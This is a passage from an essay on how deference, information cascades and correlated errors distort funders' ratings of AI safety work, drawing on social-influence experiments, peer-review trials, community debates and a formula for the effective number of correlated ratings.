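| Grantmaker | Own signal | Correct total | Justified confidence that Tern is good | Naive total | Naive grantmaker's confidence |
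|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 70% | +1 | 70% |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | 84% | +2 | 84% |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 70% | +2 | 84% |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 50% | +4 | 97% |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 30% | +8 | 99.9% |
| 6 | −1 | −2 | 16% | +16 | over 99.999% |

The third grantmaker counts the first signal twice, once from the first total and once from the second, which already included it. This repetition compounds, so by the sixth grantmaker the first signal counts 16 times, as much as all the others combined. The second counts 8 times, and the sixth grantmaker's own signal counts once. In a rational cascade, confidence stays at 75% however many people join, but naive raters become more certain with each repetition, even as evidence against their view accumulates.

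This is compatible with the finding that people copy too little. Suppose each rater gives every earlier total only 30% of the weight they give their own signal, but still treats each one as new evidence. By the seventh rater, the first rater's signal counts slightly more than the seventh's own, and by the twentieth it counts more than 30 times as much as the twentieth's own. Raters who undervalue what others know, as people did in the laboratory sequences, could therefore still become overconfident after a long run of similar ratings if they also fail to notice repetition.

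People rating AI safety work have many chances to mistake one repeated opinion for several independent ones. A grantmaker might hear the same praise of Tern from a colleague, a podcast and another funder without learning that all three got it from one researcher. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in the field.

### When copying is not rational

A deference cascade is a run of ratings that repeat an earlier or more prominent person's view, whether or not doing so is rational. The term fits what people usually suspect in AI safety. It is broader than "information cascade" because it also covers ratings by naive imitators and by raters who have looked at the evidence and disagree with a leading figure, but repeat that figure's view because they hope to work for them.

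Banerjee contrasts his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers imitate one another partly to persuade an employer of their ability. In Banerjee's model, people gain only from choosing correctly. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, studied the motive to conform in one version of their laboratory experiment, which rewarded people when their reports matched other people's. Many AI safety raters may want both to judge correctly and to agree with other raters.

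The two kinds of cascade should respond differently to new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on punishment, or on a wish to be like others, gets harder to break as more people join, while an information cascade does not. If raters had favoured sparse autoencoders only because they inferred that earlier raters knew something, a public test with disappointing results, like Google DeepMind's in March 2025, should quickly have led many of them to rely on their own evidence again. Raters who were afraid of annoying a future employer would have been just as afraid after reading it. However, a slow response would not prove that raters were afraid, because some may have had good evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders.

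Questioning grantmakers in private could also help to tell the two apart. A grantmaker in an information cascade sincerely believes that Tern is probably good and would say so in confidence, but might report an unfavourable signal if asked only what their own investigation found. A grantmaker who is protecting their career might admit in confidence that they think Tern is bad. Anonymity alone would not have revealed Chloe's 4, because 8 was her sincere overall rating.

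## What happens when raters see earlier scores

In the urn experiments, people saw strangers' guesses about coloured balls. Researchers have also tested how seeing earlier opinions affects people's judgements of songs, online comments and scientific papers. These subjects are closer to what a funder asks about, but none of the experiments used ratings of AI safety work, so applying their results to such ratings is an extrapolation. The closest experiment is a trial at a large machine-learning conference.

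### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

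Seeing the counts changed how well songs did. The gap between hits and flops was wider in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than chance would explain. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

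In that experiment, the songs were arranged randomly. In a second one, the site listed them in order of downloads, and their success became more unequal and less predictable. Some of that change may have come from people trying whatever was at the top of the list, without taking a high position as a sign of quality.

Someone who saw only one world would have seen a clear favourite and had no reason to suspect that listeners in another world preferred a different song. AI safety funders are in the same position, because they can't rerun the field's history to see whether the same organisation would come out on top. The effect on AI safety ratings may be weaker, though, because choosing a song is largely a matter of taste, like judging the lecturer's accent.

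### One random vote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. The researchers randomly chose some comments to vote up and others to vote down, and left the rest alone. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. When the researchers had voted a comment up, the next viewer was 32% more likely to vote it up too, and its final score was 25% higher on average.

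Random downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but other users responded by upvoting the comment, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiment, suggested to MIT News that the site's users might have had a general habit of upvoting.

An early vote could raise the final score by changing people's opinions or by changing who votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the random votes led more people to vote, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. The share of positive votes changed within subgroups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

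*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) partly reversed these results on Reddit. The experiment randomly gave about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with about a third of each getting no vote. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. A downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and comments by 37%. Reddit shows high-scoring comments first, whereas the site in the earlier experiment ordered them by time, so an early downvote on Reddit may have moved a comment to where few people would see it and correct the score. The averages are less certain than they look because a handful of posts and comments had enormous scores.

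Many AI safety researchers use LessWrong, a discussion forum where readers vote on posts and comments. A post there, *Meta*, pointed out that the 2013 experiment was relevant to the forum's own votes, although its author thought that LessWrong users generally voted well. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on LessWrong. Users of the news site followed earlier positive votes on politics, business and culture, but not on economics or information technology. AI safety includes both policy and technical work, so the result on LessWrong is hard to predict.

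### Estimates with a right answer

Songs and comments have no true score, so these experiments can't show whether seeing other people's opinions makes a group less accurate. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used factual questions instead, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The 144 students, in groups of 12, each answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw their group's average answer on some questions, everyone's individual answers on others, and neither on the rest.

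When students could see other answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. An equation that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain what this means for someone collecting ratings:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

All three terms use squared distances. Individual errors are measured from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Suppose that an AI safety project deserves a 6, and three raters working alone give it 3, 5 and 7. Their average is 5, so its squared error is 1. Diversity is 2.67 and the average individual error is 3.67. The raters then see one another's scores and change their own to 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Diversity falls to 0.17 and the average individual error falls to 1.17, so the raters are closer to the truth on average.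 But their average score is still 5, so it is no more accurate for a funder who relies on it.

The funder has also lost the warning of a wide spread in scores. The first three scores ranged from 3 to 7, which included the correct answer of 6. The revised scores range from 4.5 to 5.5, which seems to rule it out. Lorenz and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. After students saw other answers, a range around the middle had to extend about one answer further on each side to include the truth. Yet these students became more confident than students who had seen no other answers.

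*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes the lack of improvement as surprising, because earlier studies had found that feedback made estimates more accurate. The error did fall slightly in the 2011 experiment, which Lorenz and colleagues attributed to their choice of questions. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high. Those few raised the average that everyone saw, which happened to pull the low guesses towards the truth.

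Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a clearer improvement. They asked groups of 40 people to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone first answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In 13 of the groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. The error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, and 12 of the 13 groups improved. When people saw no other answers, the group's error barely fell, from 0.69 to 0.68.

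The groups improved because people whose answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more, even when they disagreed with their neighbours by the same amount. Accurate first answers therefore had more influence on the final average. Seeing earlier scores could help AI safety raters in the same way if those who know little about a project also change their scores more readily than those who know a lot.

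In another 13 groups, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. When the central answer pulled the group in the right direction, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it pulled the wrong way, which happened on 27 of 57 questions, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The researchers had chosen the central person at random, and people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another. A leading AI safety researcher probably knows more than a randomly chosen rater, so following one might do less harm than it did here, or even help, but any mistake they make still spreads to everyone who follows them.

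Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, describes this kind of centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Centralisation can't explain why the 2011 and 2017 results differ, though, because the Swiss groups had no central member either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on centralisation together with how the first answers are distributed.

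The two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In the 2017 groups without a central member, the error of the average answer fell by about 11%, while the spread of answers fell by about 43%. As in the Swiss experiment, people's answers converged much more than they improved. A funder who took close scores as a sign of accuracy would have become far too confident.

### When experts see other experts' opinions

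Evidence from peer review suggests that experts respond to one another's scores. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which reviewers could see other reviewers' scores. The experiment found that social influence strongly affected the experts' evaluations. The paper also cites an analysis of conference reviews in which reviewers moved towards the average of the first scores after authors had replied.

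Such changes may be improvements, since a second reviewer may have noticed a mistake the first one missed, but an experiment by Hofer and others in 2000 gives some reason for doubt. Reviewers judged the quality of hospital care and discussed their judgments in pairs. Discussion brought each pair's judgments closer together, but not closer to those of other pairs. If the pairs had all been moving towards the right answer, they should also have moved towards each other. Similarly, two panels of AI safety grantmakers could each reach a firm consensus on the same project and still disagree with each other as much as before.

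### Who speaks first at a machine-learning conference

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first reviewer to speak in a paper's discussion influences the decision on that paper at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Each reviewer first scored the paper from 1 to 6 and wrote a review independently. Reviewers could then read the other reviews and the authors' reply, discuss the paper online and change their scores. Senior reviewers and the conference organisers made the final decision.

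The researchers wanted borderline papers, so they selected 1,544 whose first scores were middling and included at least one score of 4 or more and one of 3 or less. This only partly worked, since senior reviewers later classed 30% of the selected papers as borderline, compared with 18% of other papers.

For a random half of the papers, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers kept the mix of participants similar, so the main difference between the two halves was who spoke first. The organisers gave the first reviewer two days before telling everyone else that the discussion was open. None of the participants knew about the experiment.

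Not every reviewer did as asked, but the requests had a large effect on who started the discussion. The most positive reviewer started 53% of discussions when asked to go first and 9% when the most negative reviewer was asked instead.

| | Most positive reviewer asked first | Most negative reviewer asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Average initial score from the reviewer who spoke first | 4.03 | 2.76 |
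| Change in first speaker's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in average score of all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in spread of scores (standard deviation) | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The conference accepted slightly fewer papers when the most positive reviewer went first, whereas it should have accepted more if the group had followed the first speaker. If the order made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it isn't good evidence of an effect in the opposite direction either.

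The result limits how large the expected effect could be. The 95% confidence interval runs from an 8-point disadvantage to a 1-point advantage for papers whose most positive reviewer was asked first. The requests changed who went first for only about 44% of papers, so the advantage for those papers could be about twice as large, but still only 2 or 3 percentage points.

The spread of scores fell by about a fifth, so reviewers influenced one another in some way. First speakers moved their scores towards the average instead of drawing the other reviewers' scores towards their own. The trial can't separate the effects of reading the other scores, the discussion and the authors' reply, because every reviewer had access to all three.

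### Why writing a review first may have helped

ICML reviewers had studied the paper, chosen a score and explained it in writing before the discussion began. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that people may stick to opinions they have already formed, and that the analytical nature of reviewing may make them less suggestible. The first message also added little new information, because everyone could already read the first speaker's review, along with reviews by people who disagreed.

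Earlier studies of group discussion give a reason to be cautious about this explanation. In a 1987 experiment by McGuire and others, people stated their opinions privately before a discussion, yet the first proposal predicted the group's decision better than those opinions did. So stating opinions beforehand doesn't always seem to protect a group from the first speaker's influence. But the first speakers had chosen to go first, and they may have been the most forceful members, who would have dominated the discussion whenever they spoke. Weisband found in 1992 that first speakers chosen at random had much less influence, though her groups knew the choice was random, which may have made them less inclined to follow.

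The ICML reviewers all started with an opinion, so the trial didn't test what happens when raters see a score before forming one. An invented example shows why that could matter. Four raters study the same AI safety project. One thinks it deserves an 8, and the other three think it deserves a 4. Suppose that anyone who sees other scores moves halfway from their own opinion to the average of the scores they have seen. If all four raters record a score before seeing any others, each then moves halfway to the average of the four scores.

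| How the raters give their scores | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All four score alone | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 5.0 |
| All four score alone, then revise | 6.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 5.0 |
| They score in turn, enthusiast first | 8, 6, 5.5, 5.25 | 6.2 |
| They score in turn, enthusiast last | 4, 4, 4, 6 | 4.5 |

In the second row, as at ICML, scores converge but the average stays the same because the increases and decreases cancel out. In the last two rows, only later raters can respond to earlier ones, so the order changes the average by 1.7 points even though the raters' private opinions of the project stay the same. Raters are equally suggestible in all three rows, so the steady average at ICML is not evidence that the average would hold steady when people score in turn.

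### Votes, spreadsheets and discussions in AI safety

Votes on a forum post about AI safety are most like the votes on the news site. Readers can see the running total before they vote, and most have not already recorded an opinion. They can also abstain, which a grantmaker with an assigned proposal usually can't. An author's friends and followers may be among the first to see a post. If so, the first votes would be less random than in the experiment and would more often favour well-known authors. A funder who reads a high total as the judgment of hundreds of people may partly be seeing the effect of the first few votes.

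Grantmakers who write down their scores for a proposal before opening a shared spreadsheet are in much the same position as the ICML reviewers. If they open it first and fill in their own row below a colleague's 8, they are scoring in turn, as in the last two rows of the table. The finished spreadsheet could look identical in both cases. Timestamps for each score would help to tell them apart, but wouldn't show whether someone had looked at the other rows first.

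The ICML trial is a poor guide to panels that discuss projects before anyone ranks them. The older discussion experiments are more like this situation, because a confident or senior person can choose to speak first and the others may not yet have an opinion to defend. But the groups in those experiments worked on simple problems, and experienced grantmakers might be harder to sway.

The arrangement with one person at the centre may be the hardest to notice, because raters can be in it even if they fill in separate forms and never see one another's scores. If they have all read a prominent researcher's published verdict on Tern, they are in much the same position as the 39 people who could see only one answer.

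## Deference to leading figures in the AI safety community

How much deference to leading researchers distorts ratings of AI safety work depends on how many people defer to them and which researchers they defer to. One survey covered this directly, but for forecasts rather than ratings of organisations. People in the field have also argued at length about whether they defer too much or too little.

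### Whom people follow on AI timelines

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will become extremely capable. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next four, Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, each came up roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Yudkowsky did much to found the field and its oldest research institute, MIRI. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the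 same people at the top.

The organisers thought that some of these people held highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They therefore also counted the responses by group, with Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one group, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo alone in a third. Three of the five people respondents named most often, excluding themselves, were in the first group. A respondent who chose Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky may have thought they were consulting three opinions when they were relying largely on one set of assumptions. The organisers acknowledged that other groupings were possible.

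Anyone could answer the survey, and the organisers doubted that their sample was representative even of forum users. They also asked respondents to rank people but not to say how much weight they gave each one, so someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra could give the same three names, in the same order, as someone who relied on all three about equally.

The line between deferring and having one's own view was also unclear. A respondent who had read Cotra's report, checked two of its assumptions and adopted its date could reasonably have named either Cotra or themselves. One commenter suspected that people liked to claim a view of their own. Another thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, because people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no independent view. One respondent later wondered whether they had claimed independence when they had only absorbed some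 intuitions and beliefs from the people around them. The survey may therefore understate deference, especially since some of the people named less often may themselves have been following the leading figures.

Someone can rely on Cotra for the date when extremely capable AI will arrive and still judge the invented Tern Research for themselves, but the forecast can affect their rating indirectly. Suppose a training programme will take eight years to produce senior researchers. A grantmaker who expects extremely capable AI in five years will probably rate the programme lower than one who expects it in 25. If ten grantmakers take their date from Cotra, an error in her forecast will push all ten ratings in the same direction, even if each grantmaker studied the programme independently.

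### Complaints about too much deference

Joey Savoie, who co-founded a charity incubator, complained in *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) that highly involved effective altruists often chose a cause or a career without investigating it. He still thought that a newcomer with little time was right to give to charities recommended by GiveWell, a professional charity evaluator. He illustrated the problem with an invented person, Sally, who has spent several hundred hours learning about effective altruism and knows of unusual opportunities that most people have missed. She investigates a couple of them for several dozen hours, then gives her money to the movement's main funds because she assumes their full-time staff know better. The staff may well know more than Sally overall, but they never learn what she found out, just as Tern's funder never learned why Chloe first thought Tern's research deserved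 a 4.

Savoie also thought that people should defer less on questions of value. GiveWell can estimate which charity saves the most lives, but it is much less sure how to compare saving a life with raising someone's income. Similarly, a leading AI researcher may be an excellent judge of Tern's experiments but no better than other people at weighing a small reduction in extinction risk against preventing harm today.

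Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguished believing someone because they know more from going along with their decision because they are in charge. A junior grantmaker may process a grant that their boss has approved while privately thinking it a mistake. Organisations get things done this way, and it doesn't distort ratings as long as nobody mistakes the junior's cooperation for agreement. But people can move from one kind of deference to the other, partly because a boss often does know more. Cotton-Barratt also noted that a high-status person may be impressed by juniors who seem to have reached the same view independently, since that suggests good judgment. This gives juniors a reason to present a borrowed opinion as their own, which someone collecting ratings would then count as independent evidence.

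Michael Plant commented that he found the essay chilling. He thought it asked people to defer more to authority at a time when the movement had just gained a lot of money and its central organisations were promoting one agenda. Cotton-Barratt answered that he wanted to prevent blind obedience by separating the two kinds of deference, and would if anything prefer slightly less deference overall. Plant was more worried about people who wouldn't engage with arguments. When he talked about how to measure wellbeing, listeners often told him that his case seemed plausible and they had no objections, but they would defer to GiveWell anyway.

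Most of these examples concern charity in general, but more recent testimony comes from AI safety itself. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) describes newcomers at workshops asking "established experts" what was important and what they should work on. Its author, who had mentored people in several programmes, including MATS, tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus" but never worked out how to do so. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), the same author regrets having given a technical explanation for a choice of research. The author thinks it would have been more honest to start with "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", then add that the work seemed interesting and that they knew mathematics.

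That post also blames deference to Yudkowsky for the whole field putting, in the author's view, too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build extremely capable AI. This claim is closer to ratings of AI safety work than the timelines survey is, because it concerns which kinds of work people thought worth doing. But the author's own reasons make the blame hard to assign, since a field that attracts people who know mathematics might favour technical research even if none of them had heard of Yudkowsky.

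### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's risk estimates

In 2022, Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He worried that newcomers were particularly likely to defer to famous figures and might not know how widely opinions varied. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

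As evidence, Garfinkel listed earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. Around 2001, he apparently expected his small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making a breakthrough that needed little computing power, whereas progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of it.

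Garfinkel warned readers that he had cherry-picked these examples, which limits what they can show. A forecaster who gets 5 of 10 bold predictions wrong will have as long a list of failures as one who gets 5 of 60 wrong. One critic objected that the post listed only negative examples, even though its title was about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. After the discussion, Garfinkel agreed that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion. He said he should have either defended it more fully or presented the list as just some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. But he still thought that people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers.

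He also still thought that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of it. A pioneer has had more time to think about the idea, but may be attached to it, or may have been early only because they were too confident. The same caution applies when the founder of a research field rates work in it. This was part of Hendrycks's concern when he accused interpretability researchers of hero worship.

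Garfinkel saw evidence of deference in the strong reaction to an essay in which Yudkowsky said that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". The essay contained no substantial new arguments, and Garfinkel thought that a similar one by anyone else would have had much less impact. His explanation is plausible, but a strong reaction shows only that people paid attention. They may have responded to the essay's bleakness without changing their own estimates.

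One alignment researcher replied that a mixed record came with working on new questions, and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making big claims. The researcher thought Yudkowsky was useful for identifying which ideas deserved attention, and that people could follow his general direction while correcting for his overconfidence. The researcher saw the community's strong move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as much better evidence in his favour. But this is good evidence only if people moved because they had examined the arguments, since counting the agreement of people who simply trusted Yudkowsky means counting his own opinion again.

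Another researcher objected that the exact numbers matter to people making decisions. Preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity achieves little if AI soon does so anyway. At a 99.99% chance of extinction from AI, such work has a lasting benefit in only 1 world in 10,000, compared with 1 in 2 at a 50% chance, so it is 5,000 times less valuable. The 99.99% figure was second-hand, and someone else in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate was nearer 95%. At 95%, the work would be 10 times less valuable than at 50%, which is still enough to change what a funder supports.

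The first researcher answered that nobody should take one number from a leading figure and ignore their other views. Yudkowsky reportedly regards much existing alignment research as useless. A grantmaker who adopts his risk estimate and rates Tern highly because the danger is so great might therefore be deferring to him while reaching a conclusion he would reject.

The same researcher saw a problem with choosing people by their track records. People who report the average opinion will often look more reliable than people who report what they have worked out alone. A funder who picks raters for accuracy could therefore end up with people who mostly repeat others and whose ratings add little to what the funder already knows.

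### Why people should sometimes defer more

Stefan Schubert, replying to Savoie, thought that many effective altruists deferred too little. He argued that when people weigh the effects of an action, they should generally give their own beliefs no more weight than other people's. Most people give their own beliefs far more weight. Effective altruists had moved away from that habit, but he doubted that they had moved far enough. His view fits the results of the urn experiments, though participants in those experiments were deciding whether to copy anonymous strangers, not famous researchers.

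When another reader asked for specific examples, Schubert described a pattern in which people criticise a long-standing practice without considering that its supporters may have thought about it for much longer. He admitted that anyone who found the criticisms convincing would disagree with him. Judging whether a critic deferred too little therefore requires first judging whether the critic was right, and AI safety has few results that could settle such questions.

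Savoie answered by citing his own charity incubator and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was giving large sums to effective altruist causes. Both had gone ahead against the advice of more experienced people. FTX collapsed five months after Savoie's reply, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. The experienced advisers may not have foreseen this, but FTX no longer supports Savoie's argument. His more general point still holds, because a community in which everyone defers may miss good long shots that most experts reject.

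Kokotajlo doubted that effective altruists deferred more than the graduate students and law students he had known. He thought they were more likely to admit it, because their community expects people to back up their claims and accepts deference as a reason. Another commenter replied that effective altruists still deferred a lot by the standards they claimed to follow. Kokotajlo agreed and said he was particularly frustrated by deference on AI timelines, a subject he knew a lot about. He later suggested the timelines survey, in which he turned out to be one of the people others deferred to.

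The most practical argument for deference is that nobody has time to check everything. A grantmaker who spent a week on each of the field's 67 technical organisations would need more than a year, and by then the first reviews would be out of date. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests choosing one question every month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now. Specialists also know things that a week's reading wouldn't reveal, such as which results other teams have failed to reproduce.

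However, people usually become specialists in a subject because they already think it is important. In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's essay, a commenter, Emrik, pointed out that experts on a hypothesis are often among the people most heavily selected for believing it. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders know the most about them, but researchers who thought the method was hopeless probably went to work on something else. A funder who asks only the remaining specialists may get ratings that are well informed but consistently too high.

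Even when someone is worth listening to, averaging their opinion with one's own can be the wrong way to use it. Emrik explained why in a comment on Savoie's post, and a case with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Anna and Ben both start out thinking that Tern is equally likely to be good or bad. Anna's evidence brings her to 70%, and Ben's separate evidence, which is equally trustworthy, brings him to 60%. If Anna averages the two, she gets 65%. But both of them found evidence in Tern's favour, so she should become more confident:

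odds that Tern is good = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.60 / 0.40) = 3.5

This is a probability of 78%. If Ben had no evidence of his own and got his 60% from a podcast that Anna had already taken into account, she should stay at 70%. So Anna can't tell how far to follow Ben unless she knows how he reached his opinion.

Emrik also suggested that the right amount of deference depends on a person's role. Decision-makers, such as grantmakers, should use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions. Experts whom others rely on should be much more reluctant to change their views to match other people's, because the community learns more from their independent impressions. A third group, whom he called explorers, should deliberately look where others aren't looking, even if this makes them wrong more often. Distinguishing these roles removes much of the apparent conflict between Schubert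 and Savoie. A funder may be right to follow a leading researcher when choosing a grant, while the raters who advise that funder would be more useful if they didn't defer to the researcher.

### Whether one-way deference avoids double counting

In the same discussion of *Deferring*, Emrik gave some reasons for optimism about the effective altruism community, though he called these reasons controversial. He said that people with less status tended to defer to people with more, while those at the top tried to think differently from one another. He argued that as long as opinions flowed mostly downwards, there would be fewer loops in which people counted the same evidence twice, and leading figures could more easily correct a mistaken consensus.

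One-way deference, in which junior researchers defer to a leading researcher but not the reverse, prevents one kind of error. Suppose the leading researcher praises a piece of work and three junior colleagues repeat the praise. If the researcher takes their agreement as confirmation and becomes more confident, the juniors may become more confident too, and everyone's confidence will rise without any new evidence. This can't happen if the researcher ignores what the juniors think.

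But people further down a chain of deference can still count the same evidence more than once. Three days before Emrik's comment, another commenter, calebp, had described a conversation in which Jemima makes a claim from her own experience. Mark defers to her because she has more experience, Mary agrees because two people already do, and Bill agrees because three do. Although each person defers only to those who spoke earlier, Bill thinks he has three pieces of evidence when he has one. If each person would be right 70% of the time when judging alone, agreement among three independent people would justify 93% confidence, but Jemima's claim alone justifies only 70%.

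The same thing happens to a funder who counts followers' ratings as well as their leader's. Suppose six people rate Tern. A leading researcher gives it 8. Three juniors would each have given it 5, but defer and write 8. Two other raters, working independently, give it 4 and 6.

| How the funder gets the average | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports an independent impression | 8, 5, 5, 5, 4, 6 | 5.5 |
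| The juniors defer and the funder counts everyone | 8, 8, 8, 8, 4, 6 | 7.0 |
| The juniors defer and the funder leaves them out | 8, 4, 6 | 6.0 |

Nobody influenced the leading researcher, so there was no loop. But the researcher's opinion now makes up four of the six ratings instead of one. The funder can avoid this problem only by identifying the raters who deferred and leaving out their ratings, and even then it loses the three scores of 5. Many raters defer only partly, which makes it harder to decide how much their ratings should count.

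Cotton-Barratt also warned that when people with independent views change their minds, the change can take time to reach those who defer to them. If the leading researcher finds a serious flaw in Tern's work and lowers the 8 to a 4, the three juniors may go on giving it 8 for months. The funder would then see three people who seem to disagree with the researcher, although all three got their opinion from the researcher. Cotton-Barratt was less worried about groups that openly rely on a single source, such as one expert report, because everyone can see what they are doing.

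One-way deference also keeps leading researchers from learning what juniors know. A junior who has worked at Tern may know that it ran too few tests, but if juniors only listen, the leading researcher won't find out. One-way deference doesn't guarantee that the people at the top are independent of one another, either. A funder who asked only Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky, and none of their followers, could still get much the same opinion three times.

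## How much evidence many correlated ratings carry

A funder who hears much the same opinion from three people has more evidence than one rating would give, but less than three independent ratings would. The amount depends on how strongly the raters' errors are correlated, and a short formula can be used to calculate it. The formula applies to any ratings, including those of AI safety work, if its assumptions hold. The measurements and experiments in this section come from other fields, and nobody appears to have measured how strongly AI safety raters' errors are correlated.

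### The effective number of ratings

Each rating is the true value of the work plus an error. Suppose that every rater's errors average zero over many projects and have the same variance σ² (the average squared error). Suppose also that the errors of any two raters have the same correlation, ρ. A funder who averages n ratings wants to know the variance of the average error. Squaring the sum of n errors produces n squared errors, which are each σ² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different raters' errors, which are each ρσ² on average. Dividing the total by n² gives:

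variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent ratings would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the number of independent ratings that would be as informative:

effective number of ratings = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) compared experts whose errors are correlated with the number of independent experts who would provide the same amount of information. If every pair of experts' errors has the same positive correlation ρ, this effective number approaches 1/ρ as more experts are added, but never reaches it.

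| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a funder who goes from 3 raters to 100 gains the equivalent of 1.4 independent ratings. Clemen and Winkler called such ceilings "remarkably low". The ceiling exists because averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs between raters. The shared error remains, just as the halo in the earlier example added 1.5 points to Tern's average however many criteria the funder used.

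A constant error doesn't affect ρ. If every rater scores every project a point too high, the average is also a point too high, but the projects stay in the right order. The errors that matter here vary from project to project, as when raters overrate the projects of famous founders and underrate the rest.

### Agreement and shared error

A funder can't find ρ by checking how closely ratings agree, because ρ is the correlation between raters' errors. Raters may also agree because they are all correct, which doesn't make their ratings less informative. Suppose the true quality of projects has a variance of 9 and each rater adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Two raters' scores will have a correlation of 0.9 because both mostly follow the true quality. But their errors are unrelated, so twenty of these ratings count as twenty independent ratings. Using 0.9 as ρ in the formula would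 wrongly give 1.1.

Raters whose scores differ can still share much of their error. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, an error that all raters share has a variance of 1, and each rater's own error has a variance of 2. Any two raters' scores then have a correlation of only 0.5, which looks like healthy disagreement. But a third of each rater's error variance is shared, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.33, and twenty ratings carry only as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones.

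It is easy to confuse the two correlations because both appear in equations of the same form. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, set out an equation by Robin Hogarth for how closely a group's average follows the truth:

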